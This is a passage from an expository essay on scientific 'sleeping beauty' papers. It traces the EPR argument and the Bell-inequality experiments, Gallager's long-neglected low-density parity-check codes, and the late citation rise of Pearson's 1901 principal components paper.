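Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. No wave function gives a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum. Bohr held that the particle does not have both. In *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?* (1935), Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that the particle does have both, and that the theory leaves something out.

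They imagined two particles that interact and then move far apart, with positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ along a line and momenta $p_1$ and $p_2$, such that

$$x_1 - x_2 = d, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 0$$

where $d$ is a fixed distance. Quantum mechanics allows both equations to hold exactly, although it allows neither particle an exact position and momentum of its own.

We can now work out the second particle's position by measuring the first's position, or its momentum by measuring the first's momentum, without touching the second particle. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen proposed that if we can predict a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then something real corresponds to that quantity. They also assumed locality, which here means that a measurement on one particle cannot change what is real about the other, distant one. On these assumptions, the second particle must have had both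 a definite position and a definite momentum all along. No wave function gives definite values for both, so they concluded that quantum mechanics is incomplete.

An obvious objection is that nobody can measure both quantities on the first particle at once, so perhaps only one of them is ever real for the second. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen anticipated this. They replied that the reality of the second particle's position would then depend on what somebody does to the first, and that "no reasonable definition of reality could be expected to permit this." Their argument therefore depends on locality.

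Podolsky wrote the text, and Einstein disliked it. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his complaint to Erwin Schrödinger that the essential thing had been "smothered by the formalism". Einstein's own version of the argument needs only one quantity, such as position. If measuring the first particle's position reveals the second's, and cannot have affected the second particle, then the second particle already had a position that the wave function did not specify. Either the wave function is an incomplete description, or distant objects are not independent of each other.

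### Why physicists left it alone

Leading physicists knew about the paper at once. By July 1935 Schrödinger was discussing it with Wolfgang Pauli, Max Born and others. He thought the published reactions missed the point, as if someone had answered "Chicago is bitterly cold" with "Florida is very hot". In the same months he introduced the word "entanglement" for the kind of link between the two particles. The delay was therefore in using the paper, and citation counts probably exaggerate even that delay. Wiseman, in *From Einstein's Theorem to Bell's Theorem*, recalls that until about the mid-1980s physicists almost universally called entangled states "EPR-correlated states", after the authors' initials. Many of those mentions were probably hidden citations, of the kind that Meng and colleagues counted.

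Bohr (1935) replied to the paper under the same title, *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality be Considered Complete?*, and objected that its criterion of reality was ambiguous. He granted that measuring the first particle does not mechanically disturb the second, but held that it influences "the very conditions which define the possible types of predictions" about the second. Someone who has measured the first particle's position can predict only the second's position, so in Bohr's view they are not justified in also attributing a momentum to the second.

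This doesn't seem to answer Einstein's simpler version, which involves only one quantity. Wiseman calls Bohr's reply a quagmire, and points out that a 1983 anthology reprinted it with the pages in the wrong order and nobody noticed before publication. But most physicists were busy applying quantum mechanics and content to let Bohr defend its foundations.

Physicists also believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that hidden variables could not complete quantum mechanics. Hidden variables are properties that particles have but the wave function omits. The proof rested on an unwarranted assumption. The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, but she published in an obscure philosophy journal and had little effect. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that worked, but most physicists assumed it must be wrong.

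Bohm's theory made the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, which helped opponents dismiss the whole subject as philosophy. Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, quotes their dismissals, including Pauli's "artificial metaphysics". In his influential textbook, Albert Messiah told students that no further experiment could decide the controversy and that it now belonged to the philosophy of science. This was a reasonable view in 1958, because Einstein and Bohr expected the same results from any measurement anyone could then propose and disagreed about what the results meant.

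### Bell's theorem

John Bell, a physicist from Belfast, worked on particle theory and accelerator design, and joined CERN, the European laboratory in Geneva, in 1960. Bohm's papers impressed him because they did what von Neumann had supposedly proved impossible. Von Neumann's book had not been published in English, so a German-born colleague described it to Bell, who thought he could see which assumption in the proof was unreasonable. In 1953 Bell offered his supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or accelerators. Peierls chose accelerators, and Bell set foundations aside for ten years.

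Bell returned to the subject during a leave in the United States. In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can instantly affect another far away, and Bell wanted to know whether every hidden-variable theory had to share this feature. In *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, Bell (1964) expressed the locality that Einstein had insisted on in mathematical form and showed that it contradicts the statistical predictions of quantum mechanics. The disagreement between Einstein and Bohr now had a measurable consequence.

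Almost nobody at first noticed Bell's paper, which would eventually revive interest in Einstein's. It appeared in *Physics*, a new journal that closed in 1968. Freire found only three papers that cited it before the first proposals to test it appeared in 1969, one by Bell himself and two letters that missed the point. In July 1969 a colloquium at Cambridge brought together physicists, including Bohm, who were interested in alternatives to quantum theory, and none of them cited Bell in its proceedings.

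Two Americans, John Clauser and Abner Shimony, came across Bell's work independently. Clauser was finishing a doctorate on cosmic microwaves at Columbia University, and Shimony taught physics and philosophy in Boston. Clauser's letter to Bell in February 1969 was the first serious reaction Bell had received in about five years. Shimony had already set a student, Michael Horne, to work on an experiment when he saw that Clauser had announced the same plan. "We were scooped," he told Horne, then telephoned Clauser and proposed that they work together. The three of them and Richard Holt of Harvard published a version of Bell's inequality that could be tested with real equipment.

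### The bound of 2

Suppose that a source sends pairs of photons in opposite directions, one to a polarizer on the left and one to a polarizer on the right. Each photon gives the result +1 or −1. The experimenter can turn the left polarizer to either of two angles, and the right one to either of two others. If Einstein was right, each photon carries its answer to both possible questions. Call the left photon's answers $A$ and $A'$ and the right photon's $B$ and $B'$, and combine them as

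$$S = AB - AB' + A'B + A'B' = A(B-B') + A'(B+B')$$

If $B$ and $B'$ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. So $S$ is +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Locality is needed because $A$ has to be the same number whichever angle the experimenter chooses on the right.

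In practice each pair yields only one of the four products, so experimenters average each product over a different batch of pairs. For photons in a suitable entangled state, quantum mechanics predicts an average product of $\cos 2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two polarizers.

| Left polarizer | Right polarizer | Angle between | Predicted average | Sign in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
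| 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 | + |
| 0° | 67.5° | 67.5° | −0.707 | − |
| 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 | + |
| 45° | 67.5° | 22.5° | 0.707 | + |

The total is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, which no assignment of fixed answers can reach. Bell in 1971, and Clauser and Horne in 1974, extended the argument to theories in which the particles carry probabilities instead of fixed answers. The experiments therefore test locality rather than determinism.

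In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins of Berkeley measured pairs of photons from calcium atoms and presented the work as an example of the problem that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had described. They set their polarizers only at 0° and 90° to each other, where quantum mechanics and local theories can agree perfectly. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) attributes the 1935 paper's long neglect to experimenters' inability to test its claims. By 1967, at least, the apparatus was nearly good enough, but Kocher and Commins did not know of Bell's paper and so had no reason to turn a polarizer by 22.5°.

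### The experiments, 1972 to 1982

Clauser moved to Berkeley and rebuilt the calcium experiment with Stuart Freedman, a student of Commins. Clauser hoped quantum mechanics would fail, but Shimony put the odds at a million to one in the theory's favour. After 200 hours of counting, Freedman and Clauser found a violation of Bell's inequality by 6.3 standard deviations, according to *2022 Nobel Prize in Physics and the End of Mechanistic Materialism* (2023).

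At Harvard, Holt and his supervisor Francis Pipkin got the opposite result with mercury atoms. They searched for an error and found none, but still did not believe the measurement, partly because quantum mechanics had succeeded everywhere else. They circulated the result as a preprint and never published it. Clauser repeated the experiment with different polarizers and found agreement with quantum mechanics. In Texas, Edward Fry and Randall Thompson ran another version of the experiment with a tunable laser, which excited exactly the atomic state they wanted and cut the counting time to 80 minutes.

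In Paris, Alain Aspect and his colleagues carried out three tests of Bell's inequality. The second used polarizers with two outputs, so that a photon gave a positive signal for either result. In the third, a fast switch sent each photon to one of two polarizers while it was in flight, to rule out any unknown influence travelling between the two ends at up to the speed of light. Most of the teams used forms of the inequality in which the limit for local theories is 0 instead of 2.

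| Experiment | Local limit | Quantum prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauser, 1976 | 0 | 0.0348 | 0.0385 ± 0.0093 |
| Fry and Thompson, 1976 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.046 ± 0.014 |
| Aspect, first test, 1981 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.0572 ± 0.0043 |
| Aspect, two outputs, 1982 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.697 ± 0.015 |
| Aspect, switching in flight, 1982 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.101 ± 0.020 |

Quantum mechanics predicts 2.70 for the two-output test, instead of 2.83, because real equipment is imperfect. The measured value is more than 40 standard deviations above 2. The test still left a gap, because the detectors caught only a small fraction of the photons and the experimenters had to assume that these were a fair sample. In 1983 three physicists built a local model that exploited this assumption. Later tests have also favoured quantum mechanics.

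### What it cost to work on foundations

Clauser never got a faculty job. His former supervisor at Columbia called this kind of work "junk science" and wrote letters warning people not to hire him for it. The chairman of one physics department asked a colleague whether what Clauser was doing was real physics. When Clauser went to see Richard Feynman about the experiment, Feynman told him to come back when he had found an error in quantum theory's predictions. *The Laureates of the Nobel Prize in Physics 2022. Some personal memories* (2023) states that Clauser lost an academic career because of the experiment. Freire is more careful, since American physics was also short of jobs in the early 1970s, but the letters he has show that prejudice against the subject influenced some of the people making hiring decisions.

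Others met milder versions of the same attitude. Reviewers for the National Science Foundation rejected Fry's first grant application, saying the foundation should not waste money on fruitless pursuits. He got funding elsewhere after attaching a letter from the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner and presenting the test of Bell's inequality as one of several uses for a general technique. When Aspect came to discuss his plans, Bell's first question was "Have you a permanent position?" Aspect had one. Even in 1976, Bell opened a talk to particle physicists, *Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Experiments*, by wondering how to "hold the attention of such serious people with philosophy".

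The discouragement was uneven, however. Holt remembered little interest at Harvard but no hostility, and his colleague Costas Papaliolios won tenure there while openly working on hidden variables. Another historian asked several of the experimenters whether the work had harmed their standing, funding or job prospects, and all said it had not.

The journals' record is also mixed. *Physical Review Letters* printed the 1969 proposal and most of the main experiments, and in 1967 one of its referees urged Papaliolios to continue his tests of hidden variables. Much of the theoretical argument took place in *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed Swiss newsletter that published 36 issues between 1973 and 1984 without the usual refereeing. People could argue there quickly and speculatively, but publishing there could hardly have helped a young physicist find a job.

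Prejudice probably delayed the tests of Bell's theorem by a few years. It explains less of the neglect in the preceding three decades, when even a physicist with a secure job and an interest in philosophy had no experiment to propose. Attitudes later changed. Feynman heard Aspect speak in 1984 and wrote to him that the talk was excellent. The historian David Kaiser told the journalist Dan Garisto that "philosophically inclined physicists have a seat at the table now", unlike in Bell's day.

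### Tests or applications

Bell turned the question raised by the 1935 argument into a test, which experimenters carried out between 1972 and 1982. Later, physicists found practical uses for entangled particles. In one form of quantum cryptography, two people measure entangled pairs to obtain a shared secret key. An eavesdropper who intercepts the particles weakens the correlations between the two people's results, so they can detect her. Quantum computers also use entanglement.

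Redner's counts allow a comparison of the two. An earlier version of his study, *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, divides the citations at 1990 instead of 1980, so combining the versions gives three periods. The last row is a range because the earlier version contains two different totals.

| Period | Citations in *Physical Review* journals | Per year |
|---|---|---|
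| 1935–1979 | 36 | 0.8 |
| 1980–1989 | about 46 | about 5 |
| 1990–2003 | 450 to 515 | 32 to 37 |

The first successful test, in 1972, had hardly any effect on citations of the 1935 paper. The yearly rate increased about sixfold in the decade of Aspect's experiments, but from almost nothing. The large rise came after 1990, and Redner attributes it to quantum information, which includes quantum cryptography and computing. Growth in the number of physics papers cannot account for it, because the journals took about 15 years to double their output. In 1993, Charles Bennett and colleagues published one of the new field's most heavily cited papers, with "Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen channels" in its title. They showed how to transfer a particle's quantum state to a distant place using an ordinary message and an entangled pair. If the 1935 paper has a prince in the bibliometric sense, Bennett's paper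 is a better candidate than Bell's.

The computed awakening year agrees only loosely with this. Ke and colleagues calculate 1994 from Web of Science data, but 1987 when they count only citations from the American Physical Society's journals. Bell's paper has a similar history. It received 144 citations up to 1982 and had more than 2,000 by 2005.

The rise in citations therefore coincides much more closely with practical use than with the tests. But the applications also owe much to the tests. CERN credits the experiments of the 1970s with establishing the base for the later technology, and physicists learned from them how to produce and count entangled photons. Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for both the tests and early work in quantum information. The prize came 32 years after Bell's death and 28 years after the awakening, so it had no part in the revival.

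### What became of Einstein's conclusion

Einstein hoped that a more complete theory would restore locality. The experiments excluded every such theory, except those that rely on remaining gaps in the tests. His dilemma still holds, since the wave function cannot be complete if distant objects are independent. But Bell had shown that adding to the wave function does not make them independent, because the additions have to be non-local too. Bohm's theory completes quantum mechanics non-locally, and Bell remarked that it resolved the paradox "in the way which Einstein would have liked least".

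Physicists still disagree about what they must give up. Garisto writes that the experiments ruled out locality. Wiseman concludes only that either locality or the reality of unmeasured properties must be abandoned. Neither reading supports what Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen believed in 1935. Physicists who have cited their paper since 1990 mostly need the entangled pair, which the three introduced to show that something was wrong with the theory.

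Bell's 1964 paper recovered the old argument, starting from it and naming it in the title. Bell used the version in Bohm's 1951 textbook, which had replaced position and momentum with the spins of two particles, which are much easier to analyse and measure. Physicists working on quantum cryptography in the 1990s could learn what they needed from later books, so many of the recent citations of the 1935 paper are probably acknowledgements. The argument had its most important influence in 1964, thirty years before the paper's computed awakening.

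## Gallager's error-correcting codes, 1962 to 1996

In his 1960 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes, which protect digital messages against noise. He soon tested them on some of the largest computers of the time, whereas the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen went almost thirty years without an experiment that could bear on it. The codes now protect data in Wi-Fi and 5G, but engineers largely ignored them until the mid-1990s. The computers of the 1960s were too slow, which is the usual explanation for the delay, but this does not account for its last ten years or so.

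### Redundancy and the Shannon limit

An error-correcting code adds extra digits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. The crudest code sends every digit three times and lets the receiver take the majority, which cuts the speed to a third. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that far better codes exist. Suppose a channel has a bandwidth of $W$ hertz and its signal is $\text{SNR}$ times as strong as its random noise. A suitable code can then make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate $R$, in bits per second, that satisfies

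$$R < W \log_2(1+\text{SNR})$$

No code can do this at a higher rate, and engineers call this maximum rate the Shannon limit. With 1,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 1,000 bits a second. Raising it to 2,000 requires a signal three times as strong as the noise. Engineers measure how far a code falls short of the limit by the extra signal power it needs, in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is a factor of about two.

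Shannon showed that a long code chosen at random will almost certainly work, but he didn't show how to decode it. A block that carries 252 message bits can hold any of about $7\times10^{75}$ messages, too many for any decoder to compare each one with what it received. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes the half century engineers spent looking for codes that came close to Shannon's limit and that a real machine could decode.

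### Finding a flipped digit

A parity check requires a given set of digits to contain an even number of 1s. In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1962) proposed long blocks with many checks, each covering only a few digits. His example has 20 digits and 15 checks, with four digits in each check and each digit in three checks.

Suppose noise flips digit 1. All 15 checks held when the block was sent, so the three that cover digit 1 now fail and the other twelve still hold.

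| Failed check | Digits it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 1, 5, 9, 13 |
| 11 | 1, 6, 12, 18 |

Digit 1 is in all three failed checks, and no other digit is in more than one. Gallager's simpler decoder changes every digit that is in more than a fixed number of failed checks. If that number is one, the decoder changes only digit 1, and every check holds again.

Correcting two errors can take two rounds. If digits 1 and 2 both flip, check 1 still holds because it covers both, while checks 6, 7, 11 and 12 fail. Digits 1 and 2 are each in two of the failed checks, but so is digit 6, which is correct. The decoder changes all three, which corrects 1 and 2 but makes 6 wrong. Now checks 2, 7 and 11 fail. Digit 6 is in all of them, so the next round corrects it.

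### Passing estimates back and forth

A receiver usually knows more about a digit than whether it looks like a 0 or a 1, because a strong signal is more trustworthy than a weak one. Costello and Forney estimate that discarding this information costs 2 to 3 dB. Gallager's better decoder therefore keeps a probability for each digit. If the other digits in a check contain an even number of 1s, the digit in question must be a 0, and the probability of this is

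$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1+\prod_l (1-2P_l)\right]$$

where $P_l$ is the probability that the $l$-th of the other digits is a 1.

For example, a digit might arrive as a 1 with a 90% chance of being right, while the other three digits in each of its checks all look like 0s, each with a 10% chance of being a 1. Each check then gives a probability of $(1+0.8^3)/2$, or 75.6%, that the digit is really a 0. Combining the three checks with the received signal lowers the probability of a 1 from 90% to 23%. The decoder does this for every digit and uses the revised probabilities in the next round.

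The method works only if the decoder doesn't count the same evidence twice. When it uses a digit's probability in a check, it leaves out whatever that check contributed in the previous round. Evidence can still return by a longer route, through other digits and checks. David Forney, speaking to MIT News in 2010, compared this to hearing one rumour repeatedly from the same people and starting to believe it. Sparse checks in a long block make these routes long. Sparse checks also keep the work per digit in each round constant regardless of block length, so Gallager could use the long blocks that Shannon's theorem requires.

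### What Gallager could show in 1962

Gallager simulated 1,000 blocks of 504 digits, with 32 errors in each. Half the digits in each block carried the message. The decoder corrected 974 of the blocks. Gallager wrote that no other known scheme of this rate could correct so many errors with a reasonable amount of computation.

In a smaller but more striking test, Gallager simulated sending 13 blocks over a noisy channel. On that channel, a receiver that first decides whether each digit is a 0 or a 1 cannot communicate reliably above 0.37 message bits per digit. Gallager sent 0.4 bits per digit, used the probabilities of each digit being a 0 or a 1 in decoding, and recovered 11 of the 13 blocks.

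Gallager also had evidence against many engineers' belief that every simple decoder would become impractical above the cutoff rate. Sequential decoding, the leading method of the time, needs an unmanageable amount of computation above that rate. On a channel that flips 7% of the digits, the cutoff rate is about 0.41 bits per digit and the Shannon limit is about 0.63. Gallager calculated that his codes could work on this channel at 0.5 bits per digit, and wrote that this disproved the conjecture. Yet MacKay (1999) reports in *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* that many people went on believing it for a long time.

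The amount of computation required was a serious obstacle. An IBM 7090, a room-sized mainframe, needed about 0.1 seconds per decoding round for a block of 500 digits, and most blocks in one of Gallager's experiments took 9 to 19 rounds. At that speed, it decoded between 130 and 280 message bits a second, while ordinary telephone links then carried 1,200 or 2,400. Gallager sketched a faster machine that would work on all digits at once, but the number of adders and amplifiers it needed grew with the length of the block.

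Slow computers also limited the evidence Gallager could collect. He tested only conditions so noisy that more than one block in 10,000 failed, because rarer failures took too long to observe. He also used short blocks, although these codes perform better with longer ones. At the IBM 7090's speed, decoding a block of 20,000 digits would have taken about 80 seconds, and decoding 10,000 such blocks would have taken more than nine days.

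Gallager made modest claims for the codes. In a book also called *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1963) described them as one of the "three or four most promising approaches" and concluded that no scheme was best for every situation. He later told MIT News that he had had an inkling of how good they were but also suspected that they might not be.

### The competition

Some rival methods already worked on real equipment. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built a sequential decoder and used it to send about 7,500 bits a second over a telephone circuit. James Massey's threshold decoding needed little more than shift registers and a few adders. In 1962 the founders of Codex, a company Gallager helped create, built their business around his and Massey's codes. Codex made hundreds of threshold decoders, but according to Costello and Forney it never seriously considered implementing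 the low-density codes.

Most academic work went into algebraic codes, which guarantee that any two valid blocks differ in a minimum number of places. These codes filled the textbooks, although their usual decoders discarded information about how reliable each received digit was. In 1971 a speaker at a workshop in Florida argued that coding theorists were a small, inbred group isolated from reality. People remember the talk as "coding is dead". Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back with an integrated circuit in his hand and said it was the future of coding.

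Jacobs's company, Linkabit, promoted a different method, the Viterbi algorithm of 1967, and produced a fairly cheap chip for it around 1975. NASA combined this algorithm with an algebraic code in a concatenated code, a type Forney had introduced in 1966. The combination needed about 2.5 dB, or 78%, more power than the Shannon limit requires. Gallager later suggested that people had perhaps forgotten his codes because they assumed concatenated codes were better in practice.

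Gallager's text was never hard to find. The Marconi Society's *Robert G. Gallager* notes that a 1974 volume of key papers reprinted the 1962 article. MacKay cites a paper by Victor Zyablov and Mark Pinsker that proved further good properties of his codes and gave a practical decoder.

In 1981 Michael Tanner generalised Gallager's scheme, which had partly inspired him. He drew a code as a network with one kind of node for digits and another for checks, with lines joining each check to the digits it covers. He then allowed each check to be any small code instead of a single parity rule. He argued that decoding by many simple, repeated operations suited large integrated circuits, and that such codes "may well compete with current convolutional techniques in some applications". Convolutional codes were the family that Linkabit's chips decoded. Engineers largely forgot Tanner's paper too. In the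 1990s Niclas Wiberg, a doctoral student in Sweden, discovered late in his thesis work that Tanner had anticipated many of his results.

### Turbo codes and the reinvention

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. A turbo encoder computes one set of check digits from the message and another from the same message in scrambled order. Two decoders then exchange probabilities over many rounds. Berrou, who taught circuit design, got the idea by wondering whether feedback could improve a decoder as it does a turbocharged engine. The code came within 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit, meaning it needed about 17% more power than the minimum, and decoding it was about as complex as decoding NASA's standard code. Many listeners thought the three must have made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

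Turbo codes showed coding theorists that exchanging estimates could let a practical decoder work well beyond the cutoff rate, as Gallager had argued in 1962. *The renaissance of Gallager's low-density parity-check codes* (Richardson, 2003) dates the end of the neglect to this discovery. But turbo codes did not lead engineers straight back to Gallager's paper. Daniel Spielman, a doctoral student at MIT, where Gallager still taught, and David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, arrived at similar codes independently of each other.

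MacKay worked with Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist in Toronto. They began with a different design, in which the message consists mostly of 0s and the decoder exploits that fact. MacKay and Neal (1996), in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, write that they "eventually reinvented" both Gallager's codes and his decoder. According to MacKay's later account, they generalised their own design and then realised that they had rediscovered Gallager's work. They had found it by the time they finished their first paper on the subject, MacKay's *Good Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* (1995), which cites his 1962 article. They presented the paper at a conference that December. Neal (2006), in *Software for Low Density Parity Check Codes*, also calls it a reinvention. These are the two men's own accounts, but they are believable because the men started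 from a different design and had nothing to gain by crediting Gallager.

MacKay and Neal tested blocks of about 13,000 to 65,000 digits. Their codes clearly beat the standard ones used in satellite communication and came almost as close to the Shannon limit as turbo codes. Decoding took about 800 operations per bit. In every failure they observed, the decoder reported the failure instead of delivering a wrong message, so a receiver could request the block again.

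Gallager's original text was still useful after the reinvention. MacKay used one of its simulation techniques to predict how very long codes would behave. He also repeated the 1960s experiments on short blocks and got much the same results. In *Analysis of Low Density Codes and Improved Designs Using Irregular Graphs*, Luby, Mitzenmacher and colleagues started from Gallager's codes and let some digits belong to many more checks than others. With this change and blocks of ten million digits, later designers came within 0.04 dB of the limit, which means they used less than 1% more power than the minimum.

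By 2006 the codes were in standards for satellite television and fast Ethernet, and engineers were considering them for Wi-Fi. *LDPC Codes*, a set of teaching notes, lists Wi-Fi and 5G among the later applications, and the World Science Festival's *Robert Gallager* describes the codes as a major error-correction technique in 5G.

### Hardware or habit

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. The ideas that lose can then look like failures. Gallager's codes fit this description well in the 1960s and much of the 1970s, when computers could neither run them fast enough to be useful nor test them at the lengths where they excel. MacKay and Neal remark that engineers could have decoded such codes "thirty-five years ago", which is true of Gallager's short blocks but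 hardly of the long ones that demonstrated the codes' strength in 1996.

Costello and Forney also find the early neglect easy to explain, but not its continuation into the mid-1990s. NASA's choices in those later years are hard to reconcile with a shortage of computing power. A fraction of a decibel matters a great deal in deep-space communication, and NASA could do almost any amount of decoding on the ground. Around 1992, to rescue the Galileo mission after its main antenna failed to open, engineers used a decoder that tracked 16,384 states for every message bit, which is far more work than the 800 operations of MacKay and Neal's decoder. MacKay could decode most of his blocks in a few seconds on a Sparc I, a 1989 desktop workstation.

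The early shortage of hardware probably continued to hold back Gallager's codes after it ended. While his decoder was too expensive, rival methods gained textbooks, companies, a NASA standard and a cheap chip. An engineer in 1985 who wanted a dependable decoder had good reason to buy that chip. Sequential decoding also had to wait for hardware, and by the time electronics could support it, the Viterbi algorithm had become more attractive. Hooker similarly argues that specialised hardware makes it harder to depart from established approaches.

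Researchers looking for better codes had less excuse for overlooking Gallager's. Their belief that the cutoff rate was a practical limit did not depend on chip prices, and the article that contradicted it was in a standard collection. By about 1990, anyone with a workstation could have simulated a long Gallager code overnight and seen how far it exceeded the supposed limit. Researchers from physics, statistics and computer science finally did so after a circuit designer had shown that the limit was not real.

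## Pearson's principal components and Hummers's graphite oxide

Gallager's codes had almost no users for thirty years, although engineers who needed better codes would have gained by reading him. Other papers can go almost uncited for decades and then collect thousands of citations without anyone having overlooked their ideas. Two of the highest-scoring papers on Ke and colleagues' list seem to be examples. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data has a beauty coefficient of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. A 1958 paper by William Hummers and Richard Offeman on oxidising graphite has the second-highest coefficient on the list, 10,769, and an awakening year of 2007.

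Journalists took such scores at face value. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* reported that Pearson's paper took more than a century "to get any attention at all".

### A line through ten points

Pearson wanted to fit a straight line to points when both coordinates are uncertain. The usual method, regression, treats one variable as exactly known and counts errors only in the other. Predicting a man's height from the length of his leg therefore gives a different line from predicting leg length from height. Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, chose instead the line that makes the sum of the squared perpendicular distances from the points as small as possible. He worked through an example with ten points:

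| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| $y$ | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Pearson's best-fitting line passes through the mean of the points, (3.82, 3.70), with a slope of −0.546. The two regression lines have slopes of −0.540 and −0.566.

The same line also solves a different problem. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point's squared distance from the mean equals the square of its position along the line plus the square of its distance from the line. The first quantity does not depend on the line, so the line that keeps the perpendicular distances smallest also spreads the points out most along its length. In Pearson's example, $x$ has a variance of 5.64 and $y$ of 1.72, which add up to 7.36. Measured along the line the variance is 7.30, and across it only 0.06. One number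 per point,

$$z = 0.878\,(x-3.82) - 0.479\,(y-3.70)$$

therefore keeps 99% of the variation in the two original ones. It runs from −4.41 for the first point to 4.20 for the last.

This number is the first principal component, and the method is now called principal component analysis (PCA). With more variables, the analyst next finds the combination with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues in the same way. A few components are often enough. In a textbook example from Jolliffe (2002), which uses seven body measurements of 28 students, two components keep 80% of the variation, and the first roughly measures each student's overall size.

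### A century of use

Pearson's method was in use within a year. De Leeuw (2013), in *History of Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis*, reports that MacDonell, a co-worker of Pearson's, applied it in 1902 to seven physical traits of 3,000 criminals. Snow (1911) extended it in *On restricted lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, which appeared in the same journal as Pearson's paper. An early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, lists Pearson's paper as a reference on fitting "principal axes".

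Jolliffe finds very little relevant work after that until 1933, when the statistician Harold Hotelling derived the same components in a different way. Psychologists were trying to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors. Hotelling looked for uncorrelated combinations of the scores with the greatest possible variance, named them principal components, and showed how to calculate them by successive approximation. He probably worked independently of Pearson. *Simplified calculation of principal components*, his 1936 sequel, does not cite Pearson, though that is weak evidence because the sequel is about computation.

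If scientists ever neglected Pearson's idea, it was during these three decades and for some time afterwards. The main obstacle was the arithmetic. Pearson thought his method easy to apply but admitted that it became cumbersome with four or more variables. Jolliffe considers it hardly feasible by hand beyond about four, and it is most useful with many more. Applications multiplied when electronic computers spread. Several papers of the 1960s became standard references on PCA, and in 1999 and 2000 alone more than 2,000 articles, in fields as different as genetics, oceanography and quality control, mentioned it in their titles, abstracts or keywords.

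Statisticians also remembered where principal components came from. Cyril Burt's 1949 history of the method had Pearson's name in the title, and a 1975 anthology included Pearson's paper alongside Hotelling's.

All of this happened before 2002, the awakening year of Pearson's paper. Hotelling's 1933 paper also scores high, with a beauty coefficient of 446 and an awakening year of 1994. Scientists had already used PCA for decades by both dates, so awakening years don't mark when ideas were discovered.

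### What changed around 2002

More people were using PCA, but that is only part of the explanation, because most of them never cited Pearson. His publisher once counted 2,761 articles citing him, fewer than the number of PCA articles published every three years at the 1999–2000 rate. A small change in the share of PCA users who cited him could therefore have had a large effect on the citation curve. To score 3,978 by 2011, when the data end, a 1901 paper must have received at least 73 citations in its peak year. If 1,000 PCA papers appeared that year, just over 7% of them would have had to cite Pearson.

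Citations did shift toward older papers in this period. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), by the Google Scholar team, found that 13% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least 20 years old, a share 36% higher than in 1990. It credits the change to the ease of finding old articles online. *Reviving the past* (2015) adds that Google Scholar ranks much-cited papers, which tend to be old, near the top. But *Back to the past* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, 2016) reports an objection from the researchers Davis and Cochran that the trend began decades before Google. A 36% rise is also far too small to revive Pearson's paper by itself. Easy access through his publisher cannot have started the rise in citations to the paper either, because the publisher put it online only in June 2010.

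Authors can also cite a paper without opening it. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *A mathematical theory of citing*, argue from the spread of misprints that scientists copy most of their references from other papers' lists. In their basic model, an author cites a few random papers from the previous year and copies some of their references, regardless of what those older works contain. They report that this model can produce sleeping beauties. According to *Benford's law* (2017), Burrell showed in 2005 that purely random citation can also produce them, without any prince. Chance alone probably can't account for a score like Pearson's, because the null models of Ke and colleagues fell far short in physics. But copying could have spread the reference quickly once citing it became customary.

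Researchers could also pick up the Pearson citation from software manuals. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, a guide to one part of a widely used statistics package, states that Pearson originated PCA and Hotelling later developed it. Another SAS reference list gives the volume of Pearson's journal as 6, which is the series number; the volume is 2. A user could run the analysis, cite its origin and repeat this error without having read Pearson's paper.

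Some recent readers may have gone back to Pearson for his geometry. De Leeuw describes a family of methods, popular in computer science, that replace Pearson's straight lines and flat planes with curves and curved surfaces. But a biologist running PCA in 2005 got the method from a textbook or a program, and most of the new citations probably just acknowledge him.

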